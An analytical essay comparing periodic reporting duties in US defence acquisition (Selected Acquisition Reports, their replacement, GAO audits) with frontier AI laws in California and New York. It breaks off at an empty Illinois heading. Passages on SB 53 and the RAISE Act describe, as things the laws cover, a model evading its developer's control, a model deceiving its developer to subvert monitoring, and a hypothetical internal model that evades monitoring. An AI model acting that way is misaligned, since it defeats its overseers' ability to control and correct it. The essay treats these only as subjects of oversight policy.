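# Periodic reporting requirements in defence acquisition and frontier AI: do they improve oversight or replace action?

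## What periodic reporting requirements are and how they could displace action

A periodic reporting requirement is a legal duty to send specified information to an overseer at fixed intervals, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The overseer is a body that could act on the report, such as a legislature, one of its committees or a regulator. In the United States, reporting duties are as old as the federal government. The 1789 act that created the Treasury Department required its secretary to report to either chamber of Congress on matters the chambers referred to the office. In *Congressionally Mandated Reports* (2020), the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress, counted 3,359 reporting requirements in the laws of the Congress that sat from January 2017 to January 2019. More than half were in four statutes, two of which were editions of the National Defense Authorization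 Act (NDAA), the annual US defence policy law. The count includes requirements of every kind, and reports due only once were the largest group.

Complaints about the practice are also old. In 1981 the GAO, the audit body of Congress, warned that poor management of reporting requirements was affecting the timeliness and usefulness of what Congress received. A harsher complaint is that reports displace action, so that everyone involved handles documents while the underlying problem remains unsolved. That complaint combines several claims that need different evidence, and knowing what a reporting requirement consists of helps to separate them.

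### The parts of a reporting requirement

The drafters of a reporting requirement must decide who reports, to whom, on what, how often, whether the report is public, and what its contents will trigger. In the laws that the Congressional Research Service examined, the reporter was most often a cabinet secretary, and instructions about content ranged from a "status update" to long lists of components. A detailed list makes it harder to skip an awkward subject, but it takes longer to answer.

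When a report goes to Congress as a whole, each chamber generally refers it to a single committee, so other interested committees may never see it. Some provisions also require a second recipient to review the report. For instance, a 2018 aviation law required an agency head to send a strategy for surface transport security inspectors to both the relevant committees and the head of the GAO, who had 180 days to review it.

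Cadence, the interval between periodic reports, ranged from one month to five years in the same body of law, with annual and quarterly reports the most common. Some requirements have an expiry date, but many continue until someone repeals them.

Many agencies have no general duty to publish the reports they send to Congress. A December 2022 law widened access by requiring agencies to send many of their mandated reports to the Government Publishing Office, which puts them online. The office's GovInfo page, *Congressionally Mandated Reports*, also has a table of which reports arrived on time and which were late, but it does not show whether a committee opened them. When a subject involves secrets, Congress may ask for an unclassified report with a classified annex, so that the rest can circulate.

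Only some provisions tie money or legal authority to a report. The NDAA for fiscal year 2018 barred the Army from spending more than half of its money for upgrading M113 armoured vehicles until it had sent the defence committees a strategy for the upgrade. Other laws impose a delay. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) gives the example of the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015, under which the president could not ease sanctions during a 30-day review period after sending Congress an agreement. Committees could use that time to hold hearings and Congress could use it to legislate. Both kinds of provision depend on delivery, so a weak Army strategy that covered the listed topics would have released the money just as a strong one would. A reporting requirement is stronger when the law forces a step if a reported figure crosses a legal limit.

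Reports can be periodic, triggered by an event, or one-off. A 2018 law on the opioid crisis required a periodic report. Each year for five years, the attorney general had to tell Congress how many reports of suspicious orders there had been and what the government had done in response. An event-triggered report is due only when something happens. Another 2018 law forbade the agriculture secretary to close a field office of the Natural Resources Conservation Service without notifying two committees at least 30 days beforehand. The Army's M113 strategy was a one-off report, a type that ends the duty to report once it is delivered.

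A missing report is easier to detect when reports are periodic, because anyone who knows the due date can see that it has not appeared. If a report is required only after a certain event, its absence means either that the event did not happen or that the reporter did not mention it, and the overseer may be unable to tell which. Some laws therefore require both kinds of report. Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US agencies, report on their activities twice a year. They must also report "particularly serious or flagrant problems" immediately to the agency head, who has seven days to pass the report to Congress.

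### Why overseers ask for reports

An organisation knows more about its own work than the people who oversee it. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, called this advantage hidden knowledge and considered how a legislator might learn what an agency knows. She can monitor the agency directly, but that takes so much time that it defeats much of the purpose of delegating. She can ask the agency, which may prefer not to tell her. Or she can listen to an informed third party, such as an interest group, which may mislead her for its own purposes. A reporting requirement is a standing request to the agency for information. It may also save effort, since the alternative is to negotiate for information case by case, as the Congressional Research Service's *Proposed Changes to Statutory Process for Reexamination of Congressional Reporting Requirements* (2024) points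 out.

Asking is useful only if the answer is credible, and Lupia and McCubbins built a small game to work out when it would be. A legislator can accept an agency's proposed policy change or keep the status quo, but she does not know exactly what the proposal would do. An informant who does know tells her, truthfully or not, whether the proposal is better or worse for her than the status quo. A verifier then reveals the truth with probability *v*, and an informant caught lying incurs a penalty *t*. The expected penalty for a lie is therefore *t* × *v*. An informant who would gain less than that by misleading her will tell the truth, whatever its preferences, but one who would gain more may lie. For example, a penalty of 100 with a one-in-ten chance of exposure deters only lies worth less than 10.

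The legislator can also learn from an informant whose interests she believes are close to her own, or from the fact that someone has given up something valuable to act. If none of these conditions holds, the message gives her no reason to change her mind. The game treats the legislature as one person who updates beliefs by the rules of probability, so it is a guide to what could make a report informative, not a measure of how informative real reports are.

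*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) is the best-known account of how legislators limit the effort they spend on monitoring. It separates "police patrol" oversight from "fire alarm" oversight. In a police patrol, Congress examines a sample of agency activity on its own initiative to find and discourage violations. Annual budget hearings are one form of this. In a fire alarm system, Congress sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine agency decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy. The Congressional Research Service gives an example from 2014: news outlets and an inspector general reported long waits for care at veterans' health facilities and the deaths of veterans on the waiting lists, and Congress then investigated and passed legislation. McCubbins and Schwartz argue that a legislature that relies on alarms has not necessarily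 given up its responsibilities, because it can spend its effort where somebody has already found a problem.

Periodic reports fit this scheme awkwardly. They arrive on a schedule, as a patrol does, but the organisation under oversight writes them. Lupia and McCubbins counted an agency's own report as a kind of fire alarm, because the legislator receives a signal from an informed party instead of investigating herself. If that is right, a report becomes part of a patrol only when someone on the overseer's side reads it and checks it against another source. Publication also matters, because outsiders can raise an alarm about a report that a committee has ignored only if they can see it.

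### Three ways a report could displace action

People who say that reports displace action may have the reporting organisation's workload in mind, or the overseer's decisions, or the reporting organisation's conduct.

The workload claim is that reporting crowds out the work itself by taking time and staff away from it. The Congressional Research Service notes that reports take time, money and personnel, but that doesn't establish that other work suffers. An engineer who spends a week each quarter on a report has taken a week from the project only if nobody covers the absence and the exercise taught the team nothing it needed. Good evidence of crowding out would be records showing that hours moved from testing, design or supervision into reporting, and that this work shrank or slipped as a result. The best records to compare are those from before and after a requirement began or ended. It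 would count against the claim if extra staff were hired for the reports and the main work stayed on schedule, or if managers already compiled the same figures for their own use. A counter-claim that also needs testing is that a duty to produce a plan can force an agency to attend to matters it would otherwise have put off, so that some of the hours spent on the report also advance the work.

In substitution, the overseer orders a report instead of making a decision. The Congressional Research Service describes a similar case, in which members of Congress who disagree about giving the executive a power may agree to grant it if the executive reports on how it uses that power. Whether this is substitution depends on what the members would have done without the option of requiring reports. The report took the place of a decision if a majority would have refused or limited the power, but it added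 some oversight if they would have granted the power unconditionally.

Evidence that reporting requirements replace action would therefore lie largely in the legislative record. It would consist of cases in which legislators had enough votes for a ban, a funding cut or a binding limit but adopted a reporting clause instead, and never revived the original measure even after the reports revealed problems. Evidence against substitution would be decisions that drew on the reports and would have been different if the reports' findings had been different.

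The amount of visible committee activity does not reliably show whether Congress has acted on a report. *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982), in the magazine *Regulation*, argued that Congress can steer agencies through budgets and appointments without public hearings or investigations, so a quiet committee may still have acted on what it read. A committee that holds many hearings may also have failed to act. MacDonald (2023) examined chairs' opening statements at one committee's non-legislative hearings and found that a substantial share of the hearings contained no oversight of the bureaucracy. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, studied a broader series of actions, which she took to serve as both symbol and signal, and concluded that Congress oversees the executive much more often than scholars had thought. Both findings can be true because the total depends on what is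 counted. For the same reason, counting the reports ordered, or the hearings held about them, cannot establish whether reporting has replaced action.

Paper compliance occurs when an organisation's documents improve but its conduct does not. The organisation learns what a good report looks like and produces one. Because the reports may not reflect conduct, they need to be compared with independent measures of what the organisation does, such as audit findings or test records. The sign of paper compliance is a run of reports that grow fuller and match the requirements more closely while those measures stay flat. If the measures improve after the requirement takes effect, and improve more than they do in comparable organisations with no such duty, that is evidence against paper compliance.

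The verification and penalties in Lupia and McCubbins's game only partly help against paper compliance, because they deter false statements and a company can comply on paper without making any. For example, it can truthfully report that its risk committee meets every month even if nobody follows the committee's advice. An auditor who checked only whether the committee met would find nothing wrong. To find the problem, the auditor would have to ask which decisions the committee had changed.

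Evidence for one kind of displacement is not evidence for the others. A boilerplate report takes almost no effort to write, so it takes very little time from other work, but an organisation can easily use it to comply only on paper. A careful report that takes months may improve how an organisation manages its risks and still give a legislature an excuse to put off a decision.

None of the three follows from the fact that a programme failed while filing its reports. Suppose a missile programme reports every quarter for ten years, doubles in cost and is then cancelled. The cause may have been a technical problem that no overseer could have fixed. The overseers may have read every report and decided, for most of that time, that the missile was worth the extra money. They may even have cancelled it because of what they learned from the reports, which would mean that oversight worked. Legislators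 also have good reason to order reports on whatever already worries them, so troubled programmes could easily report more than healthy ones even if reporting had no effect. Nor does a programme's success while reporting show that reporting helped. Judging the effect of reporting requires comparing the same organisation before and after a change in its reporting duties, or comparing it with a similar organisation that has none.

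Defence acquisition and frontier AI (the development of the most capable general-purpose AI models) are worth comparing because in both, a public body relies on a technically expert organisation to tell it what is happening. The comparison is also useful because defence has a long history of reporting, while frontier AI has very little. The Pentagon began sending Congress Selected Acquisition Reports on its most expensive weapon programmes in 1969, whereas SB 53, California's reporting law for AI developers, took effect in January 2026. One large difference is that Congress funds the Pentagon, a government department, but AI developers are private companies, so an overseer that dislikes what they report cannot simply cut their budgets.

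## How reporting to Congress works in US defence acquisition

For half a century, the main periodic report on American weapon programmes was the Selected Acquisition Report (SAR), which summarised the cost, schedule and performance of each of the Pentagon's costliest programmes. Congress ended the legal requirement to send SARs after fiscal 2023, and the Pentagon now sends the Modernized Selected Acquisition Report (MSAR) instead. This section starts with the SAR rules because they are far more detailed than the order that replaced them and because Congress kept adjusting them for four decades. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Department of Defense now also uses "Department of War" as a secondary designation, under an executive order of September 2025.

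### From an internal summary to a legal duty

The Pentagon began writing SARs in 1967 for its comptroller, the senior official for budgets, to focus its leaders on how programmes were performing and how plans were changing. Before then, according to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2022), nobody produced a recurring summary that let readers compare a major programme's estimates over time. The Pentagon started sending the reports to Congress in 1969, and Congress made them compulsory in 1975. In 1982 Congress rewrote the requirement as a permanent section of Title 10, the part of the U.S. Code that covers the armed forces. After two renumberings, it became section 4351.

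The reports probably crowded out little other work at first, because in 1969 Congress asked for a copy of what Pentagon managers already compiled for their own use. That may not have been true later, when Congress itself specified what the reports had to contain.

Section 4351 applied only to programmes that the Pentagon expected to cost more than $300 million for research, development and testing, or more than $1.8 billion for procurement, both in fiscal 1990 dollars. In fiscal 2020 dollars those limits were $525 million and about $3.1 billion. Full reporting began once Congress had appropriated money and the secretary of defense had decided to go ahead with developing the system. It stopped when the contractors had delivered 90% of the items or the Pentagon had spent 90% of the planned money. After notifying the armed services committees, the secretary could waive the reports for a programme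 that had not yet reached development and had neither a well-defined design nor a reasonable cost estimate.

In 2019 Congress extended the requirement to all programmes above the cost limits, regardless of their acquisition route. This added the largest programmes on the "middle tier of acquisition", a faster route for building prototypes and fielding equipment within about five years. The Department of Defense's last SARs covered 75 major programmes and 20 middle-tier ones.

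### What the reports contained

The most important figures were two measures of unit cost. Programme acquisition unit cost is the total cost of development, procurement and any construction specific to the system, divided by the number of finished items the programme will produce. Procurement unit cost is the procurement cost alone, divided by the number of items the programme will buy. A hypothetical programme for 100 aircraft, with $2 billion for development, $8 billion for procurement and no construction, would have a programme acquisition unit cost of $100 million and a procurement unit cost of $80 million.

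Each year's main report, the comprehensive annual SAR, described programmes as they stood in the quarter ending on 31 December, the first quarter of the US fiscal year. It gave both unit costs, their history since December 2001, and the baseline, meaning the approved estimate against which later changes are measured, with an analysis of the risks in that estimate. If the Pentagon had revised the original baseline, the report had to show both versions, so that a new baseline could not be used to hide cost growth. The report also had to set out the main schedule and technical risks, summarise significant developments since the programme's first SAR, and estimate the system's lifetime cost, including operation and support. If the system had a predecessor, the Pentagon had to estimate the predecessor's lifetime cost as well.

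The quarterly SARs for the rest of the year were narrower. They gave quantities, costs and unit costs, and the reasons for any change in cost or schedule since the previous report. They also covered the largest contracts and explained any departures from planned cost or schedule. The explanations committees received, however, came from the people responsible for the programme.

Section 4351 required the Pentagon to design the annual report around what the armed services committees needed for oversight. To change the contents, the Pentagon had to notify those committees and then wait 60 days. Congress also changed the list often. In 1985 it froze the annual report's contents at the fiscal 1984 pattern, then dropped the freeze a year later. It removed a requirement for detailed production data in 1994 and a measure of how complete each programme was in 1996. It added an account of significant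 software changes in 2004 and the baseline risk analysis in 2013. The Pentagon was to try out the risk analysis on five programmes in the reports for December 2014 and apply it to all programmes only from December 2019. Congress removed requirements as well as adding them, and each change made it a little harder to compare reports from different decades.

### From the programme office to Congress

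The programme office, the team that manages a weapon's development and purchase, supplied the data for each SAR. Officials at several levels of its military department (the Army, Navy or Air Force) reviewed the data. The department's civilian secretary and the chief of the armed force then had to certify that each major programme had stable requirements and enough funding to meet its objectives, and identify any risk that had increased since the last report. The data then went to the office of the under secretary of defense for acquisition and sustainment, whose staff checked them by hand for accuracy and completeness, compiled the reports and sent them to Congress.

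Certification made senior people answerable for the reports' contents, but it was slow. Officials in the under secretary's office told GAO that it tended to cause the longest delays, and the military departments had recently taken months to certify about 90 programmes. In 2020, programme offices had to submit their data by February so that the Pentagon could send the SARs to Congress in March, but the reports did not go out until 26 May.

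Only Pentagon employees handled a SAR before Congress saw it. Their checks could catch a missing figure or one that disagreed with the department's records. They were less likely to catch an optimistic estimate that the programme office, the service and the under secretary's office all wanted to believe. In the terms of Lupia and McCubbins's game, the review process had several informants but no independent verifier.

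### Deadlines and the 15% exception

The annual SAR was due within 30 days of the president's sending the budget to Congress, and each quarterly SAR within 45 days of the quarter's end. Congress set the annual deadline at 30 days in 1982, lengthened it to 60 in 1984, and shortened it to 45 in 2011 and to 30 again in 2016. Because the annual deadline depended on when the president sent the budget, a late budget also pushed back the date the SAR was legally due.

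A programme usually did not have to appear in every quarterly report. The Pentagon could leave it out if an earlier report had covered it that fiscal year and, since then, both unit costs had risen by less than 15% and no schedule milestone had slipped by six months or more.

Suppose the annual SAR gives the invented aircraft's unit cost as $100 million. By the end of March the cost has risen to $112 million, and the first flight has slipped by four months. If development and procurement costs have grown in proportion, both unit costs are up by 12%, so the Pentagon can leave the aircraft out of the report due in mid-May. By the end of June the unit cost is $116 million, 16% above the figure in the annual SAR, so the aircraft must appear in the report due in mid-August, with reasons for the increase. A six-month slip would also have put the aircraft in the report, even if its cost had not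 changed.

A programme can reach the reporting threshold on one measure of unit cost but not the other. If all of the $1.2 billion increase in the March figures had been in procurement, the procurement unit cost would have risen by exactly 15%, from $80 million to $92 million. That would have required a report, even though the programme acquisition unit cost rose by only 12%.

The quarterly SAR was thus a periodic report with an event trigger. Programme offices did not have to write, and committees did not have to read, quarterly reports on programmes where little had changed. However, the trigger measured changes only against a report from the same fiscal year, so a programme's unit cost could rise by 14% a year, from $100 million to $148 million in three years, without requiring a quarterly report. The programme's annual reports would still show the growth, and a separate law measures unit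 cost against the baseline and requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of a "Nunn-McCurdy breach" when the growth passes a legal threshold.

Congress arrived at the 15% rule by loosening a much stricter one. Under the 1982 text, the Pentagon could omit a programme only if its cost, performance and schedule had not changed at all. In 1984 Congress allowed changes of less than 5% in total programme cost and delays of less than three months. It raised the schedule limit to six months in 1986 and adopted the 15% test of unit cost in 1989. In March the aircraft's cost was up 12% and it was four months late, which would have required a report under each of the earlier rules.

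Two of these amendments changed what the test measured. The 1984 version dropped performance, so a programme could lose range or accuracy between annual reports without triggering a quarterly one, provided its cost and schedule held. In 1989 Congress switched from total cost to unit cost, which separates paying more for each item from buying more items. If the Pentagon decided to buy 120 of the invented aircraft instead of 100, at the same $80 million each, the total cost would rise by 16% while the programme acquisition unit cost fell to about $97 million. The 1984 test would have required a report on this decision, which Congress would see in the budget anyway, but the 1989 test would not.

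### The years without reports

After the SARs of May 2020, the Pentagon sent no annual set until 23 September 2022, almost 28 months later. The Department of Defense (2022) explained that it produced no SARs in 2021 because the fiscal 2022 budget covered only one year of funding. The September 2022 reports were about five months late, according to Inside Defense's *Key Issues* newsletter.

A one-year budget makes a SAR harder to produce because the report estimates what a programme will cost to completion. The procurement unit cost depends on all planned procurement spending, much of it years away. Without a plan for those years, the Pentagon would have had to reuse old figures or make up new ones outside the budget process. But section 4351 had no exception for one-year budgets, and the Pentagon could have reported on schedules, technical risks and contracts without a new long-term funding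 plan.

Congress had also gone without Selected Acquisition Reports (SARs) before 2021. The public archive kept by Washington Headquarters Services, the Pentagon's administrative support agency, has no SARs for 2000 or 2008. The agency says this is because no budget was approved in those years. SAR sets generally carry the year of their data, so the missing sets would have been due in 2001 and 2009. Like 2021, those were the first years of new presidencies, when an incoming administration has to present a budget before it has settled its long-term plans. Congress has therefore tended to lose its regular report just as a new administration takes over the programmes, though not always. The archive does have a set for 2016, which was due in 2017, the first year of the Trump administration.

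### The plan for a web-based replacement

Congress had already voted to end the SAR before the 2021 gap. The NDAA for fiscal 2020, passed in December 2019, made the report covering fiscal 2021 the last. It also widened the range of programmes that had to report until then and ordered the Pentagon to propose a new reporting method. The SAR suited programmes that followed one standard sequence of development and production. In January 2020 the Pentagon introduced six acquisition pathways, which programmes could combine or switch between. Software programmes, for instance, did not estimate costs or divide their work into phases the way shipbuilding programmes did.

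The Pentagon sent its proposal in October 2020. Congressional users would extract cost, schedule and performance data from Advana, a data platform run by the Pentagon's comptroller, instead of receiving a separate document for each programme. The platform would draw automatically on the military departments' existing systems and, once mature, give real-time information on thousands of programmes. Officials expected the change to make the data more current and to relieve a small staff of much of the manual entry and checking. The Pentagon planned to start with the fiscal 2022 reporting cycle, which began in October 2021.

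GAO audited the preparations between December 2020 and February 2022 and found that the Pentagon had not decided what to report, which programmes to cover, how to make the reports timelier, or how Congress would get access. The Pentagon had set data standards for five of the six pathways and identified almost 600 data elements to collect across them. But it had not decided which of these elements Congress would receive, and officials were no longer sure that all six pathways would be included.

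Officials had also scaled back the promise of real-time data, telling GAO that they would not update Advana continuously. Congress would get the latest official figure for each measure, and the funding figures would change once a year with the president's budget. Officials had no plan to speed up certification, the step they blamed for the longest delays. A faster computer system would therefore have improved the stages before and after certification, but not certification itself.

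A more basic problem was that, for security reasons, nobody outside the Pentagon's network could use Advana. Officials were considering giving congressional users department computers and credentials, but did not know how many people would need them, or whether letting users combine data from many programmes would reveal sensitive information that separate reports did not.

GAO attributed part of the trouble to weak planning. The proposal had no detailed implementation plan, dedicated funding or estimate of the staff required. Officials told the auditors that they had a rough schedule and saw no value in more detailed planning. They had no plan to measure whether Congress was satisfied with the result, and on some questions they were waiting for legislators to say what they wanted. GAO recommended a dedicated implementation team and a plan with milestones, and the Pentagon agreed to both.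 The audit is good evidence about preparations in late 2021, but GAO could not test whether a finished system would serve Congress better than the SAR, because no such system existed.

Because progress was slow, Congress extended the SAR requirement through fiscal 2023 in the NDAA for fiscal 2022, passed in December 2021. The act also required recurring demonstrations of the new system, starting by March 2022. A year later, the NDAA for fiscal 2023 required the secretary of defense to have a replacement in place by 30 June 2023. The replacement had to give the defence committees access to acquisition reporting "updated on a not less than quarterly basis" and produce the information needed for the law on unit cost growth, because that law did not end with the SAR.

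A committee can easily notice a missed report, but it may not realise that a figure in a database is out of date if it never logs in. A dated report also preserves what the Pentagon estimated at the time, whereas a database does so only if it stores old versions. But a good database would let committee staff compare programmes without copying figures out of dozens of documents.

### What the Pentagon sends now

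The last SARs under section 4351 accompanied the budget for fiscal 2024. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Submits Selected Acquisition Reports to Congress* (2023) covered their release in September 2023, months after the 30-day deadline. The Department of Defense announced that MSARs would replace SARs, covering major programmes and middle-tier programmes above the cost threshold, and that it would continue to publish the reports annually. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, confirms that the SAR statute has terminated and describes the MSAR as part of the reporting system that replaced it.

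The legal requirements are now less detailed. Section 4351 specified what each report had to contain, when it was due and when the Pentagon could leave a programme out. The 2022 order for a replacement sets a minimum frequency for updates and some required uses of the data, but it leaves most of the contents to the secretary of defense.

The Pentagon has already missed a year of the new reports, issuing no comprehensive MSARs for fiscal 2024. Officials told GAO this was because the budget request had lacked a Future Years Defense Program, the department's multi-year spending plan. The department had given essentially the same reason for sending no SARs in 2021. The archive at Washington Headquarters Services lists MSARs for 2023, followed by sets labelled June 2024 and June 2025 and one for the fiscal 2027 budget, so annual reporting has resumed after a break in the comprehensive series.

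The latest MSAR shows the estimated acquisition cost of the F-35 fighter rising from $485.2 billion to $536.2 billion, according to Beycan's Turkish newspaper article *Türkiye de satın almaya çalışıyordu*. American Machinist's *Pentagon Projects 10% Rise in F-35 Program Cost* (2026) reports that this increase took place over the past three years. If the reports had appeared every year, Congress and the public might have seen the $51 billion build up in stages.

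These reports to Congress are one layer of a larger system, in which other information moves on other schedules.

| Report or review | Interval | Main recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive annual SAR (ended) | Yearly, within 30 days of the budget | Congress |
| Quarterly SAR (ended) | Second to fourth fiscal quarters, within 45 days of the quarter's end; programmes with small changes could be omitted | Congress |
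| MSAR and its reporting system | Reports released yearly; committees' access updated at least quarterly | Congress and the public |
| Data on middle-tier programmes | Twice a year | Under secretary's office |
| GAO's assessment of weapon programmes | Yearly, due by 30 March from 2020 to 2029 | Defence committees |

The Pentagon also keeps internal reports on major programmes, called Defense Acquisition Executive Summaries, which are now an important source for GAO. For its 2026 assessment of 104 programmes, GAO took most of its cost figures for major programmes from the September 2025 summaries and compared them with those from a year earlier. It also sent programme offices a questionnaire, examined budget documents, acquisition strategies and risk assessments, and interviewed officials. Where a summary was missing or incomplete, GAO used other records, including the December 2023 MSARs.

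GAO's assessment is closer than the SAR to police-patrol oversight, because an arm of Congress chooses the questions and compares the answers with other documents. It is only partly independent, since most of the cost data come from the Pentagon's own system. GAO asked how the department maintains and checks those data and judged them reliable enough for its purposes, but that does not mean the underlying estimates are right.

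## What frontier AI developers must report, and how often

Reporting rules for frontier AI developers are much newer than the Pentagon's, and they come from several governments. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York and Illinois have passed laws modelled on it that take effect in January 2027. Congress has passed no comparable law. The European Union regulates many of the same companies under its AI Act.

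*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research institute, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. AI companies have much of the relevant expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies verify their claims. In practice, the laws cover disclosure extensively but, except in Illinois and Europe, contain little about verification.

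### Who reports under SB 53, and on which risks

The act, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers.

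The reports are mainly about "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
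- carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evaded the control of its developer or user

A chatbot that gave thousands of people bad medical advice would fall outside the definition, however many of them it harmed.

### The framework and the transparency reports

A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework on its website. It must cover ten subjects, including how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors, and how it secures unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's output). The framework must also describe the thresholds the company uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk.

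The law does not say where those thresholds should be. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators before the final vote, the bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures. A company that breaks its own framework still violates the act. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives cautious companies a reason to promise less.

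The company must review the framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. If a review leads to no change, the company need not publish anything, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether it reviewed the framework carefully, or at all.

The transparency report is event-triggered and due by the time a developer deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took under the framework. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material, but they must describe and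 justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

Developers can meet this duty in a "system card", the technical document that many of them already publish with a new model. That should limit crowding out, as reusing an internal summary probably did for the first SARs. How often a company reports depends on how often it releases models and on what its own framework defines as a substantial modification.

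### The internal-use risk summary and its schedule

In SB 53, "deploy" means making a model available to a third party. A company could therefore use a powerful new model for its own research for months, or keep it in-house indefinitely, without having to publish a transparency report. The internal-use risk summary is meant to cover this gap. Large developers send it to Cal OES, the governor's emergency services office, which must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public, but legislators removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns.

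This summary is the closest thing in SB 53 to a quarterly SAR. It is due every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule specified by the large frontier developer". A developer that sets another schedule must communicate it to Cal OES in writing, with written updates as appropriate.

The clause lets a developer set its own reporting schedule without approval, as long as it tells Cal OES what the schedule is. The developer could choose to report every six months, every year, or whenever it completes a major assessment, which would make the report event-triggered rather than periodic. It can change the schedule later by notifying Cal OES again. The only limit is that the schedule must be "reasonable", which the act does not define. The state's reporting portal, described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, repeats the clause without adding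 guidance. The act gives Cal OES no procedure for rejecting a schedule it thinks is too slow, so the attorney general would have to sue and persuade a court that the schedule was unreasonable.

Suppose a company finishes an assessment on 10 January and finds that a new internal model can sometimes evade the company's monitoring. Under the default schedule, Cal OES would receive a summary within about three months. If the company had chosen to report every December, the summary could arrive eleven months after the finding, by which time the company might have replaced the model. An incident report might be due sooner, but only if the model's behaviour met the act's definition of an incident.

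One argument for a flexible schedule is that risk assessments tend to follow the training of new models, so a fixed quarterly date may fall when there is nothing new to summarise. A company that has to file anyway is likely to send boilerplate. Congress dealt with a similar problem by letting the Pentagon leave programmes with small changes out of the quarterly SAR, but it wrote the test for leaving them out into the law, whereas SB 53 lets the developer decide when to report.

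The clause also makes it harder to notice a missing report. Anyone could work out from the statute when a SAR was due, but a developer's chosen schedule is in a letter to Cal OES that nobody has to publish, so a journalist or legislator may not know when a report is due.

A company must send a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but this wording does not itself require a new assessment every three months. The company's framework must explain how it assesses those risks, and the company must follow that framework. If the framework provides for one assessment a year, the company could plausibly argue that it has something to summarise only once a year, even on the default schedule.

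### Incidents, review and penalties in California

A frontier developer of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours.

The definition is narrow, because three of its four categories require actual harm. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury, and the third category is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth, which does not require harm, covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. According to the California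 Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, late amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. If a thief copied a company's most capable model, the company would therefore not have to file an incident report with Cal OES unless someone had been hurt or a wider catastrophe had followed.

Cal OES must review the incident reports that developers submit. It has no such duty for the internal-use summaries, which are the developers' most regular report. For these, the act requires only a secure way to submit them and limits on who can see them. From January 2027, Cal OES must also send the legislature and the governor an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information on incidents, but the act does not require it to include anything from the summaries. The act's provision for passing reports to other public bodies mentions incident reports and whistleblower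 reports but not the summaries, which could therefore stay within Cal OES unread.

A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to send a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement about its risks, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Only the attorney general can bring the case, and false statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. If the chance of exposure were one in ten, the expected penalty in Lupia and McCubbins's game would be at most $100,000 per violation, while a developer counts as large only if it earns more than $500 million a year. Damage to its reputation could cost the company far more, and the act's whistleblower protections raise the chance of exposure, but the fine alone is still a weak deterrent. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million.

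### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a different kind of bill, but negotiations brought it close to California's law. Mondaq (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and, in March 2026, the amendment that finalised it. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The amendment, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses California's definitions of a frontier model, a large frontier developer and catastrophic risk. Its framework and transparency report are also nearly the same as California's. Developers report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, and they pay for the office. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that California's law has no such charge.

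New York closed the gap in California's schedule clause. Developers there must submit internal-use summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they request and the office approves. The office may share the summaries with other public bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. A company operating in both states could send California a summary once a year and still have to send New York one every quarter. That would make California's loophole less useful to developers, though Cal OES would benefit only if New York chose to share the summaries.

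Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so the developer cannot delay the deadline by prolonging its internal investigation. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's.

Large developers must also file a disclosure statement that identifies the company, its significant owners and its official contacts, and renew it every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model or other material information changes. The statement contains nothing about risk, but a developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement. Filing late costs $1,000 a day. Penalties for violating the other duties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for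 each later one.

Starting in 2028, the office must report every year to the governor, legislative leaders and the senior members of two technology committees. The report must include incident data, whatever else the office considers relevant to frontier model safety, and any changes to the law that it recommends. The office may also make rules, and the act specifically allows it to consider further reporting requirements. In defence, Congress repeatedly changed the contents of the SAR, whereas New York has given much of that job to the office that will receive the developers' reports.

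### Illinois

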